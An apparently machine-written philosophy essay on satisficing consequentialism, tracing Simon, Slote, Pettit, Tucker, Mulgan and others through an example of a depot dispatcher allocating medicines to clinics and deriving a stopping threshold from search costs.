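# Satisficing Consequentialism as a Response to Bounded Computation

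## Consequentialism, limited computation and the idea of good enough

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is morally right depends only on its consequences. For a consequentialist, breaking a promise is wrong only because of its effects on people. The classic version is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who held that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.

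The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry divides that theory into eleven claims. One of them, maximizing consequentialism, is the claim that an act is right only if no available alternative has better consequences. Most of the eleven are logically independent, so someone can reject this one and keep the others. Satisficing consequentialists do this, and hold that an act can be right when its consequences are good enough.

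Agents seldom know what their acts will bring about. Suppose that Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes in a freak accident. If actual consequences settle the matter, Alice acted wrongly. Many consequentialists find that hard to accept, and judge acts by the consequences that an agent could reasonably expect. The usual measure is expected value, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

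EV(A) = P₁V₁ + P₂V₂ + … + PₙVₙ

Here P₁ is the probability of the first outcome if the agent does A, V₁ is the value of that outcome, and so on through all n outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* entry gives an example in which the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Carrying it therefore has an expected value of 5 and leaving it an expected value of 4, so the walker should take it. If the values were instead 4 for being dry with an umbrella, 2 for being wet and 8 for being dry with free hands, the order of preference would be the same, but leaving the umbrella at home would have the higher expected value, 4.4 to 4. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough. The maximizer has to know how much better one outcome is than another, and how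 likely each is, for every option.

Critics have long objected that nobody can work out all the consequences of every possible act. The standard reply separates a criterion of rightness, which determines what makes an act right whether or not anyone can tell, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that objections from the theory's impracticality fail because they confuse the two. Bentham did not expect people to go through his calculus before each moral judgment. Similarly, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. A maximizing criterion can even forbid people to calculate utilities if those who try mostly get the sums wrong and do harm as a result.

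The reply protects the criterion, but someone who has to decide by this afternoon still needs a method.

### A dispatcher with a million plans

A dispatcher at a regional depot might have to decide only whether each of 20 clinics gets its medical supplies today or waits for next week's truck. These 20 yes-or-no choices make 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different plans. At one minute per plan, she would need two years, working day and night, to examine them all. Each additional clinic doubles the number of plans, so 30 clinics would give her more than a billion, which would take about two thousand years to examine.

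Real depots face harder allocation problems. *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (2022) concerns the allocation of eight essential medicines in Sierra Leone, including amoxicillin, oxytocin and oral rehydration salts, and draws on demand records from 1,040 medical facilities. Even if the only decision were whether to send each medicine to each facility, there would be 8,320 choices to make, and the number of possible plans would have 2,505 digits. Actual plans must also set quantities, which makes the number larger still, and how good a plan is depends on demand that nobody knows in advance.

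Ordinary life has the same structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Resource Bounded Agents* presents the philosopher John Pollock's example of a person who makes 300 decisions in a week, each with only two options. That person has 2³⁰⁰ possible plans, or roughly 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Pollock's count leaves out contingency plans, such as calling a taxi if the car will not start.

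These counts show that no one can find the best plan by checking plans one at a time, but another method might still find it. If the dispatcher's truck had unlimited room and the clinics did not affect one another, she could decide for each clinic separately and finish after 20 decisions. Her problem is harder because the truck's load is limited, so giving a crate to one clinic means another goes without it. Even then, a clever method may rule out many plans without checking them. We need results from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to know where such shortcuts stop working.

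A decision maker can also change the problem. Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who brought satisficing into economics, had helped to devise rules for companies that must smooth production when demand fluctuates. The exact problem was often too burdensome to solve, but if all the cost functions were assumed to be quadratic, the best rule became a simple linear formula. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) writes that a decision maker can look for the optimum in a simplified world or for a satisfactory solution in a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. The dispatcher could assume that every road is open and that demand will repeat last month's, then solve that problem exactly, though the resulting plan would be at best satisfactory in practice. Or she could account for the washed-out bridge and accept a plan that is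 good enough.

### Simon's model of 1955

Simon encountered this difficulty in practice long before he had a theory of it. In 1934 and 1935 he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The two agencies seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, but they continually argued over how much to spend on physical upkeep and how much on play supervision. Simon had learned from his economics books that the managers should balance the marginal return of one against that of the other. He concluded that they didn't because nobody had a way to measure what another dollar would produce on either side.

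Two decades later Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out what a chooser with such limits might do instead. The model starts from a set of alternatives, a smaller set that the chooser actually considers, the outcomes that may follow from each alternative, and a pay-off for each outcome. The maximizer of classical economics must attach a pay-off to every outcome, put all of them in one consistent order and, if outcomes are uncertain, assign each a probability. Simon wrote that there was a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. (The label "bounded rationality", now standard for this line of thought, is absent from the 1955 paper. According to Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, it first appeared in 1957.)

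Simon's main simplification was to let the pay-off take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The chooser first picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie inside that set. For the dispatcher, a satisfactory outcome might be one in which every clinic has ten days' supply of each essential medicine. She then only has to check whether each plan meets that minimum. She no longer has to estimate how much better eleven days would be than ten, or trade one clinic's surplus against another's. Simon also allowed a separate minimum for each value at stake or each person affected, and an outcome is satisfactory only if it meets all of them. A remote clinic could therefore have a higher minimum than one beside the depot, without any common scale for comparing the two.

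The obvious objection is that some satisfactory outcomes are better than others. In Simon's example, a man selling his house regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, but he would prefer the second. Simon replied that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next. He added that classing outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation to a finer scale if additional gains are worth less and less. For example, a fifth week's stock of antibiotics is probably worth less than the first to a clinic that gets a delivery every fortnight. Neither reply implies that a seller who has both offers at once may just as well take the lower one.

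Simon tested how much work this saves on two chess positions from the middle of a game. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked for a clearly won position instead of the best move. This was a rough trial by one man on two positions. Chess also suits the method because a forced win is as good a result as the game offers, so a player who finds one can't do better by searching further. The dispatcher has no such assurance, since stopping at a plan that gives every clinic ten days may mean missing one that would have given them all twelve.

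Two gaps remained, since several alternatives might be satisfactory, or none. Simon addressed the first by having the chooser examine alternatives one at a time and take the first satisfactory one. The dispatcher's choice can then depend on where she starts, and if she always starts from last week's plan, she will tend to stay near it. For the second gap, he borrowed from psychology the idea of an aspiration level, his term for the threshold, which changes with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. If the first plan she tries always gives ten days' supply for a month, the dispatcher may start to require fourteen. After a flood, she may settle for five. She could also keep the threshold at ten and widen her search to include a borrowed truck or a neighbouring depot. Simon thought that more persistent choosers would do more of this before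 lowering their threshold.

Simon showed in an appendix that a seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers could calculate the acceptance price with the highest expected return. But he doubted that real sellers know these probabilities. He expected them to start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as they saw what offers came in.

On the reading that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls common, Simon was not only describing how people decide but proposing a new standard of rational action, by which a person who satisfices has no shortcoming to excuse. Simon was more guarded in the 1955 paper. He did say that how to act rationally within one's limits is a separate question from how one might act with greater powers. But he also said that to judge one procedure more rational than another, we usually have to construct a broader criterion that covers both. If that broader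 criterion is maximizing, then satisficing is a decision procedure that serves it, and the best is still the ideal by which procedures are judged.

### From economics to ethics

The American philosopher Michael Slote brought the idea into moral theory in 1984. He borrowed the word "satisficing" from economics and coined the name "satisficing consequentialism." Philip Pettit, replying to him in the same symposium, described maximizing and satisficing as three-step procedures. The maximizer lays out the options, ranks them all, and chooses the highest-ranked one. The satisficer decides what would count as good enough, goes through the options until one meets that standard, and chooses it.

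Pettit's maximizer cannot act until all the options are ranked, which requires comparing them with one another and keeping track of the leader. The satisficer compares each option with a fixed standard, and so can forget the ones that failed and can act after looking at a single option. Unlike the maximizer, however, the satisficer needs a standard settled before the search begins, and typically ends up not knowing whether a better option was there.

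Suppose the dispatcher does know of a better plan. Hers gives every clinic ten days' supply, but a colleague has already worked out and checked one that gives every clinic twelve days' supply and takes no more money or effort to carry out. If her only reason for accepting ten days was the labour of looking further, that reason is gone, and she should use the second plan. This is the verdict of computational satisficing, which rests on the difficulty or impossibility of computing the best option. Slote defended a bolder view, basic satisficing, on which a good-enough act is right even when the agent knows of a better one that would take nothing extra to carry out. On that view, she may still use the ten-day plan.

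Anyone who offers good enough as a moral standard has to explain why an agent may settle for less than the best. If the reason is that finding the best option takes too much computation, the permission should shrink as computing improves. If the reason is something else, the permission could remain however much the dispatcher's equipment improves, but its defender has to explain the two missing days to the clinics.

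A satisficing theory must also explain how much is enough. Ten days' supply sounds sensible, but so does nine, and a low enough threshold would approve almost any plan. The threshold might be a fixed amount of good or a degree of closeness to the best available plan, which the dispatcher does not know. She could try to work out the right threshold before she starts, but if that takes as much calculation as finding the best plan, she saves no calculation by aiming lower.

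## Two different reasons for accepting less than the best

People who settle for less than the best usually have an excuse, either that looking further would take time or that doing more for others would mean giving up something they care about. Slote held that they do not always need an excuse. In his 1984 paper, *Satisficing Consequentialism*, he gave examples in which the person choosing faces neither the trouble of searching nor any sacrifice.

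### Slote's examples

A man moving to another town asks what he considers a good price for his house, given what he paid and what similar houses fetch, although he could ask for more. He isn't afraid that the house would fail to sell at a higher price, he doesn't think a better price would take too much trouble to work out, and he isn't so rich that extra money would mean nothing to him. In another example, an office worker sits beside a refrigerator full of free snacks in mid-afternoon. She had a good lunch and isn't hungry, but she would still enjoy a snack. She doesn't take one, although she isn't dieting, too busy, or worried about spoiling her dinner. In a third example, a fairy-tale hero who is offered a single wish asks for enough money for his family and himself to live comfortably, when he could have named any sum. Slote observed that readers don't normally think such a hero irrational.

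Slote then turned to people who choose on behalf of others. In one example, the car of a family with no money breaks down outside a resort hotel late one evening, and the manager offers them a free cabin. She goes down the list of empty cabins and stops at the first one that is in good repair and large enough, though a better one may be free further down. In another, a warrior who has died in a good cause gets one wish on behalf of his family, and wishes for them to be comfortably off. As Mulgan (1994) retells the story in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, the gods ask whether he means as well off as possible, and he replies that fairly well off would be good enough. He could have wished for more without giving anything up.

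Mulgan reconstructs the argument that connects the two groups of cases. If people pursuing their own good can rationally take less than the best option they know of, a consequentialist morality should allow them to do the same when pursuing everyone's good. The house seller and the fairy-tale hero are supposed to show that people often can rationally do this for their own good. Consequentialists should therefore accept that an agent may knowingly do less good than she could, as long as she does enough.

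Slote hoped that satisficing would answer the old complaint that maximizing consequentialism is too demanding. Mulgan's illustration is a well-off woman who already gives generously to charity. She can spend her remaining money on a further donation or on her children's music lessons, and she chooses the lessons, knowing that the donation would do far more good. A maximizing consequentialist has to condemn her, while a satisficing consequentialist can reply that she had already done enough. This defence has nothing to do with computation, since she knows which option is better.

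### Pettit's two theses

Pettit replied that people can have good reasons to satisfice, but that satisficing without such a reason is irrational. If someone does not know what his alternatives are, or how good they are, then "it's good enough" is a reason to take what is in front of him. But suppose he ranks option X above option Y and nothing else counts in favour of Y. Y may well be good enough, but that does not explain why he takes Y instead of X. Pettit doubted that it even makes sense to say someone ranks X above Y if he insists on Y whenever other things are equal.

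Not seeking the best is therefore different from choosing against a best that one knows about, and several of Slote's examples look weaker once we separate the two. The hotel manager stops reading the list without having found a better cabin, and the house seller has no higher offer. If either acts reasonably, thesis A can explain why, at least once we include the ordinary drawbacks of looking further, which Slote asked his readers to ignore. The fairy-tale hero knows his options, but he could always have named a larger sum, so he has no best wish to pass up. This leaves the office worker, who knows that she would enjoy the snack and has it within reach. A defender of thesis B has to say that she has some unstated reason, such as a dislike of eating when she isn't hungry, or that she is slightly irrational.

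Simon had already taken Pettit's side of this question. In a 1976 discussion of firms, which Mulgan quotes, he wrote that a firm with several alternatives at or above its aspiration level will "choose the best of those known to be available." A firm that chooses this way stops searching early but never picks the worse of two options it has already compared.

Slote later suggested that a person might justify taking the lesser option by saying that she doesn't need more, or that she is perfectly satisfied as she is. These reasons at least make sense when the person choosing is also the one who goes without. Mulgan argues that neither has an acceptable counterpart in morality, and the dispatcher's case suggests why. A nurse who runs out of antibiotics on the eleventh day does need more, and the dispatcher's satisfaction with ten days' supply would not comfort her.

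Slote could retreat to the weaker claim that the agent has no reason to prefer Y but may still pick it. Mulgan thinks Pettit's argument still applies, because picking without a reason makes sense only when the options are practically identical, like two tins of the same soup. If X is better than Y, there is a reason to take X, and someone who ignores a reason owes an explanation.

### Two offers for the same house

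Tenenbaum says in *Acting and satisficing* that a seller may reasonably accept $150,000 because it is good enough, even if she expects that holding out would probably bring more. But if she had two written offers, one of $150,000 and one of $160,000, that were alike in every other respect, it would be obviously irrational to take the lower one.

Tenenbaum uses the contrast to separate two rules. Under the general rule, every choice has a threshold of value, and the agent may take any option simply because it meets that threshold, even if a better one is available. Under the restricted rule, she may settle for less than the best only when particular features of the situation justify it, such as time pressure or the difficulty of comparing the options. The general rule can't explain the seller's two verdicts, because if $150,000 was acceptable just for being good enough, it should remain acceptable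 when someone else offers $160,000. The restricted rule can, because waiting for another buyer brings weeks of anxiety, while choosing between two existing offers doesn't.

However, a maximizer can explain them just as well. The seller wants peace of mind and an end to the viewings as well as money, and once all of these count, accepting $150,000 may be the best thing she can do. Tenenbaum describes her as a local satisficer but a global maximizer.

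This doesn't quite capture what people think about her, because it also seems reasonable for her to wait for a little more money, or a little more than that. A strict maximizer would have to say that she is exactly indifferent between all these stopping points or that only one is rational. Tenenbaum offers the maximizer two replies. The best rule of thumb for selling a house may be too coarse to distinguish between the stopping points, so any of them will do. Or she may have no precise rate at which she would trade profit for convenience.

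Tenenbaum calls a satisficing rule "proper" only if its validity does not depend on its maximizing anything. Computational satisficing is therefore not proper if its defence is that stopping early has the highest expected value. Slote needs a proper rule, but the two offers count heavily against the simplest proper rule.

Tenenbaum does think proper satisficing has a place, but his reason differs from Slote's. Many goals are vague and take a long series of actions to achieve. Someone who wants to run a marathon usually has no exact date or finishing time in mind, and many different courses of training would count as success. He argues that an agent with such a goal can't maximize, because the goal doesn't determine a maximum. More computing power wouldn't help her. This argument permits her to act when no best option exists, whereas Slote wanted to let agents pass over a best option that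 does exist.

### The free-ranking test

The colleague with the twelve-day plan gave the dispatcher one better option. Suppose that she instead receives, with no work on her part, a complete and correct ranking of all 1,048,576 plans from best to worst. The ranking already accounts for the effort of carrying out each plan and any loss from switching away from what she has begun. She only has to read the first two lines. The second plan is well above her threshold but would do somewhat less good than the first. May she carry out the second plan?

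A computational satisficer has to say no, as with the colleague's plan, but a basic satisficer can say yes. The test is useful because the two views usually agree. A dispatcher who stops after considering 50 plans and takes a good one could hold either view, and only the ranking shows the difference.

The test can mislead if she has some other reason to prefer the second plan. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, discusses what he calls transparent situations, in which an agent knows exactly what her options are and how they rank. He finds four familiar explanations of why someone might appropriately choose a lower-ranked option even then:

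- There may be no best option. A genie might offer any amount of well-being, so that for every amount a person could ask for there is a larger one.
- The agent may have a special tie to someone who does better under the lesser option, such as a member of her family.
- The options may involve goods that no common scale can compare, so that the best option by one standard is only very good by the other.
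- The better option may violate someone's rights.

Tucker calls choices of this kind motivated submaximizing. The agent would still like to do as much good as she can, but an independent consideration counts against it. In the dispatcher's case, we can rule out all four explanations. Her list is finite, so one plan is best or several tie for best. None of her relatives works at a clinic. All the plans are ranked on a single scale, and the best one breaks no promise and takes nothing from anyone who has a right to it. If she may still choose the second plan, that must be because morality requires only what is good enough.

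Few defenders of satisficing have argued that we may choose less than the best without any reason against choosing the best. According to Tucker, their arguments support motivated submaximizing, which requires such a reason, or at best fail to distinguish it from the more radical view. He thinks this is true even of Slote, whose 1989 book, *Beyond Optimizing*, accepted that we have a standing reason to choose the best. Slote's moderate person takes the best when other things are equal, and declines it only because not needing more counts as a reason against it. People also often appeal to supererogation, the idea that some good acts go beyond duty. But a firefighter who may stay out of a burning building has the danger to her own life as a reason, while the dispatcher with her ranking has no comparable reason to choose less than the best.

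Tucker defends the radical view against objections like Pettit's. He distinguishes a reason's justifying strength, which is its power to make an option appropriate to choose, from its requiring strength, which is its power to make it inappropriate not to choose that option. A strong enough opposing reason can override either effect. The pain of an operation has requiring strength, since a person should avoid it unless there is an important reason for the operation, such as saving her life. The pleasure of a snack makes eating it appropriate, but perhaps doesn't make leaving it inappropriate.

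Tucker uses this distinction to formulate a principle he calls Asymmetry. When one option is better than another, the difference in value always justifies choosing the better one, but it requires that choice only if the lesser option is not good enough. Thesis B then fails, because a person can have a reason to choose the best option and still need no opposing reason to decline it. Tucker complains that critics of satisficing assume the opposite without arguing for it.

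That is enough to show that basic satisficing is coherent, and Tucker claims no more. He is sympathetic to the view but concludes that there are currently no good arguments for or against it. Even if Asymmetry is true, it may not help the dispatcher much. For the purposes of the paper, Tucker counts an option as good enough when the agent flourishes in it. If the same standard applies to the people the dispatcher serves, ten days' supply is good enough only if they would be well off with it, and a patient who needs oxytocin on the eleventh day would not be.

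### From stinginess to murder

When the best option takes no extra effort, choosing less can look much worse than it does in the warrior's case. In Mulgan's Magic Game, Achilles is locked in a room with a computer and a keypad. The screen shows how many people in the world live in poverty. As soon as he types a number, that many people will rise above the poverty line and the door will open. Every number takes the same negligible effort to type. Achilles enters a large number well below the one on the screen, and explains that he is a satisficing consequentialist and has done enough for one day. Mulgan finds this absurd.

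The warrior seems less objectionable because we picture his family living comfortably. But Mulgan points out that he could have wished for every poor person in the world to live comfortably too. If he has to do enough for each person he could help, he has failed everyone outside his family. An ordinary donor held to that standard could hardly ever stop giving, because there is always someone else to help. Satisficing would then be about as demanding as maximizing. If only the total good has to be large enough, the theory becomes less demanding, but it also excuses Achilles. Let G be the total good that counts as enough and g the good of lifting one person out of poverty. Achilles has done his duty once he types a number of at least G/g, however many people he leaves in poverty.

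In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), Ben Bradley objected more generally that satisficing theories let an agent prevent a better outcome for no reason. He considered a series of possible versions, two of which Rogers restates in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (2010). In the absolute version, an act is right if its utility is at least some number n, or if no alternative has more utility. In the comparative version, an act is right if its utility is within n of the best available.

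Suppose the dispatcher's threshold is ten days' supply for every clinic, and her colleague has already loaded the truck with twelve. She only has to let it leave, but she takes off the surplus crates and burns them. Every clinic still gets ten days' supply, so her act is right by the absolute standard, and also by a comparative standard that allows a shortfall of two days. Rogers notes that preventing a good outcome is different from merely precluding it, as someone does by going to the duller of two films. But both standards depend only on how much good results, which is the same whether the dispatcher burns the crates or chooses a ten-day plan from a list. A satisficer therefore can't use either standard to allow the choice and forbid the burning.

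Tucker replies to Bradley that the agent does have a reason for accepting less. If one life contains nine million units of well-being and another contains nine million and one, the nine million units are a very strong reason to choose the first life, even though they are an equally strong reason to choose the second. He compares this to a choice between giving 50 units to Joe and giving 50 to Jack, where the same kind of benefit justifies either act. But this also gives the dispatcher a reason to burn the crates, since burning them also leaves every clinic with ten days' supply, and if that counts as a reason, having one does little to defend the choice.

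Mulgan's best-known example, from *How Satisficers Get Away with Murder* (2001), adds a killing. A trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff, and all of them will die unless Mary acts. She is on a bridge above the line with a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and an innocent bystander named Bob. She knows what each option will lead to, and none of them costs her anything. Turri, in *You Can’t Get Away With Murder That Easily*, lists four:

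| Mary's option | Passengers who die | Bob | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the heavy sandbag | 0 | lives | 0 |
| Throw the light sandbag | 2 | lives | 2 |
| Throw Bob in front of the trolley | 1 | dies | 2 |
| Shoot Bob, whose body stops the trolley | 0 | dies | 1 |

Mary should obviously throw the heavy sandbag. But if a satisficing theory allows her to do less than the best here, throwing the light one might count as good enough. The theory must then also permit any act with at least as good an outcome, including shooting Bob, which leaves one person dead instead of two.

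Raising the threshold does not necessarily help. Slater points out in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that shooting Bob achieves about 90 per cent of the possible good, if each life counts equally and the murder has no other bad effects. Throwing the light sandbag saves eight people out of ten, or 80 per cent. A threshold of 90 per cent would therefore allow Mary to shoot Bob but not to throw the light sandbag.

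Slater acknowledges that killing is also a problem for maximizing consequentialists. Critics have long asked them about the surgeon who could secretly kill one person and use the organs to save five. But maximizers can at least reply that the killing would have the best consequences. A satisficer who excuses Mary has to defend a murder even though throwing a sandbag would have been better by the satisficer's own standard.

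### Repairs that concede the test

Turri denies that throwing the light sandbag is good enough. On his proposal, an outcome can't count as good enough if the agent could have achieved a better one without giving up anything of appreciable personal importance. Mary would lose nothing by throwing the heavy sandbag, so only throwing that one is good enough. He adds that requiring a better outcome from someone who would lose nothing by it is not too demanding in any interesting sense.

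Turri then considers a version in which Mary's weak spine means that throwing the heavy sandbag would paralyse her. His condition no longer obliges her to throw it. He replies that the condition is only necessary, so it doesn't follow that throwing the light sandbag would be permissible, and that our intuitions are less clear when the sacrifice is so large. But suppose Mary would lose nothing of personal importance by shooting Bob. Shooting him then gives the best outcome she can achieve without a sacrifice, and throwing the light sandbag is not good enough because it leads to one more death than shooting him. This uncomfortably leaves Mary to choose between paralysing herself and killing Bob. Turri could say that becoming a killer is itself a serious personal loss, but Bob's protection would then depend on how Mary feels about killing him.

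Rogers builds a more elaborate theory to meet Bradley's challenge. Under its final principle, which *Accommodating Options* quotes, an act is right if it maximizes utility. An act that doesn't must leave the situation above a fixed threshold and no worse than it was before, and each better alternative must either leave the agent significantly worse off or not be appreciably better. A dispatcher who follows this principle can't burn the crates, and Rogers says that Mary can't shoot Bob.

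Bradley had already found one theory that lets people do less than the best only to avoid a sacrifice, so it does not allow them to prevent good outcomes for no reason. He rejected it because it would still excuse someone who lets others suffer a great loss to avoid a small one herself. Rogers requires the sacrifice to be significant compared with what is at stake.

Mulgan objected to Turri that a theory of this kind is no longer consequentialist, because it defines what people must do partly by how much they would have to sacrifice. Rogers replies that an agent's sacrifice is one of the outcomes of her act. Whether or not such a theory counts as consequentialist, these repairs change the answer to the free-ranking test. The dispatcher can use the top plan without sacrificing anything, so Turri's condition requires her to use it. Rogers counts even a somewhat better situation as appreciably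 better when the agent can bring it about with very little sacrifice, so his principle seems to require the same.

The repaired theory is also far less tolerant than the ordinary attitudes Slote described. *Accommodating Options* gives the example of someone who can take a holiday alone in Fiji or Belgium and would enjoy Fiji appreciably more. Either trip would be better than staying at home, and neither requires a sacrifice. Under Rogers's principle, going to Belgium is morally wrong. It would even be wrong to give up Fiji to pay for a friend's trip to Belgium, if the friend would enjoy Belgium appreciably less than the giver would enjoy Fiji. Slote's fairy-tale hero, who could have had a larger fortune just by asking, probably acts wrongly too.

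Other recent versions also connect the permission to burdens. Richard Yetter Chappell's theory limits how much willpower morality can demand, and Weber's *When Enough Is Not Enough* replaces the threshold with a ratio between utility and burden. Slater argues that Chappell's limit still permits murder in some cases. Suppose an agent could save two children from a collapsing building, but only by letting it crush her arms. She may refuse, but if she goes in, she ought to save both children. Chappell's rule implies this as long as saving both takes no more effort than saving one. But if the second child has a cold that the rescuer would catch, saving both is very slightly harder, and the rule allows her to sacrifice her arms and leave the second child to die. Slater constructs a murder case similarly, by making it slightly easier to shoot Bob than to move the sandbag.

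### When the better option is still unknown

Most of these objections depend on the agent knowing that a better option is available. Achilles can read the number on his screen, Mary knows what both sandbags will do, and the dispatcher has seen the surplus crates. Computational satisficing excuses none of them. Its treatment of known options matches Pettit's thesis B, and its excuse for missing unknown ones falls under thesis A. A dispatcher who stops after 50 plans may miss a better one, but examining more would delay the truck, which gives her a reason to stop.

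The murder case can still be adapted to someone who is searching. Suppose Mary has to think of her options one at a time and has decided to accept any that leaves at most two people dead. Shooting Bob meets that standard. If it occurs to her first and she follows Simon's simplest rule, which is to take the first satisfactory alternative, she will shoot him without ever noticing the sandbags. In one of Slater's cases, the agent finds it easier to go for the gun because she hates Bob. Hatred could also make the gun the first option she thinks of, and she would then spare Bob only if her threshold were strict enough to exclude killing him.

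A defender of computational satisficing can answer that Mary stopped thinking too soon. Another second's thought would have taken almost no effort and might have saved a life. Limited computation excuses her only when the drawbacks of thinking further outweigh the expected benefit. She might have that excuse if the trolley were already at the edge and shooting Bob were the only way she could think of to stop it. But then the same objection would apply to a maximizer who judged acts by their expected value, so it would not be specific to satisficing.

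Pettit also raised two difficulties that do apply to someone who is still searching. Deciding how long to deliberate may itself take deliberation, and a threshold defined by closeness to the best option seems to require finding that option first. A fixed limit of two deaths avoids the second problem, but Mary's case shows that it can end a search while looking further still has little downside. To know when she may stop, she has to weigh the downside of thinking for another second against the chance of finding a better option and how much better it would be.

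## How a stopping rule follows from the cost of computing

Mary does not know how much another second of thought is worth. Economists and statisticians have solved a simpler version of her problem, in which a seller receives offers for a house one at a time and has to decide when to stop waiting. Their solution is to accept the first offer that reaches a certain threshold, which follows from expected value once we know the cost of getting another offer.

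### The reservation value

Suppose the dispatcher draws plans at random and evaluates them one by one. She knows how common plans of each value are, but she has to evaluate a plan to learn its value, and each evaluation costs c. She can stop at any time and use the best plan she has found.

Let r be the value of her best plan so far. If the next plan is worth X, evaluating it gains her X − r when X is higher than r, and nothing otherwise, since she can keep the plan she has. The higher r is, the smaller her expected gain from another draw. At exactly one value of r, the expected gain equals the cost:

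E[max(X − r, 0)] = c

The value r is called the reservation value, or reservation price. Another evaluation gains her more on average than it costs only while her best plan is worth less than r, so she should stop at the first plan worth at least r. She doesn't have to look more than one evaluation ahead, because an evaluation that finds nothing better leaves her with the same best plan, less the fee. If another evaluation isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile then either.

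*Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter by the statistician Thomas Ferguson, works through the case in which values are uniform between 0 and 1, so that a plan is as likely to be worth about 0.1 as about 0.9. A draw then beats r with probability 1 − r, and when it does, it beats r by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain is (1 − r)²/2, and setting this equal to c gives

r = 1 − √(2c)

for any c up to 0.5. At 0.5 the threshold is zero, and she should take the first plan she draws. As c approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1.

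If each evaluation costs 0.02, the threshold is 1 − √(2 × 0.02) = 0.8. One plan in five is worth at least that much, so she evaluates five plans on average, at a total cost of 0.1. The plans she accepts are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, so their average value is 0.9. Subtracting the search cost leaves 0.8, which equals the threshold.

The two numbers match for other distributions too. Let p be the probability that a draw meets the threshold r. She needs 1/p draws on average, so her expected search cost is c/p. The expected excess over r per draw is c, and all of it comes from the fraction p of draws that meet the threshold, so an accepted plan exceeds r by c/p on average. Subtracting the search cost leaves her with r on average. She should therefore reject a plan worth less than r, because starting the search afresh is worth more.

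Other thresholds do worse. With the same uniform values and c = 0.02, the averages are:

| Threshold | Plans evaluated | Value of accepted plan | Cost of search | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.067 | 0.783 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 2 | −1.005 |

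A dispatcher who insists on a plan worth at least 0.99 loses more by searching than any plan could be worth, so she would do much better to take the first plan she drew.

She could instead decide in advance how many plans to evaluate, and then take the best of them. The best of m uniform draws is worth m/(m + 1) on average, so at 0.02 per draw she should choose six. The best of six is worth 0.857 on average, or 0.737 after subtracting 0.12 for the draws. The threshold gives her 0.8 because she can stop at once if her first plan is worth 0.95, and keep going if the first six are all poor. She also never goes back to a plan she has passed over, so the same rule is best for a house seller whose rejected buyers do not return.

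The options may also come from sources that differ in cost and potential payoff. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined a research department investigating two technologies that might make a product more cheaply. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. If the department could develop only one, it should choose alpha, which has an expected value of 55.5 against omega's 19.7. But if it can develop one and then decide whether to develop the other, it should start with omega, because the expected value is then 56.3, against 55.9 if it starts with alpha.

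Weitzman proved that the searcher should give each source a reservation price, investigate the source with the highest one first, and stop when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every remaining source. His formula, which also allows for delay, gives omega a reservation price of about 58 and alpha one of about 56. Bad outcomes below a source's reservation price don't affect that price, because the searcher can always choose something else. A dispatcher with a long-shot idea, such as borrowing the army's helicopter, may therefore do well to phone the army before she refines her ordinary plans.

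### What waiting costs the clinics

For a house hunter, the search cost c includes bus fares and lost weekends. Weitzman also counted the loss from going without what one is looking for during the search. When someone searches on behalf of other people, that loss can make up most of c.

Suppose the best plan would allow the clinics to give 500 more treatments than the worst, and evaluating a plan properly takes the dispatcher half an hour, during which the truck stands in the yard and ten patients go home untreated. Ten treatments out of 500 is 0.02, so her threshold is 0.8, or 400 more treatments than under the worst plan. On average she searches for two and a half hours, during which 50 patients go home untreated, and finds a plan that allows 450 more treatments than the worst.

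The other part of c is the good that the same computation could have done elsewhere. If the depot shares a computer with a hospital that uses it to predict outbreaks, the hospital loses an hour of predictions for every hour the depot spends on delivery plans, even if the truck isn't due to leave until the next day. So c depends on what other work is waiting for the computer, and can't be calculated from its electricity bill.

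The threshold can also change from one hour to the next. If the truck can't leave before six in the morning and nobody else needs the computer overnight, delay does the clinics no harm until six. At nine in the evening, then, the dispatcher can't justify stopping at 0.8 by saying that patients are waiting. The main downside of continuing is her own lost sleep, and a consequentialist gives her sleep no more weight than anyone else's. If another half hour's work would probably allow several more people to be treated, she should stay up. Deriving the threshold this way does little to make morality less demanding for her, which is what Slote hoped satisficing would do.

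### What the dispatcher has to know

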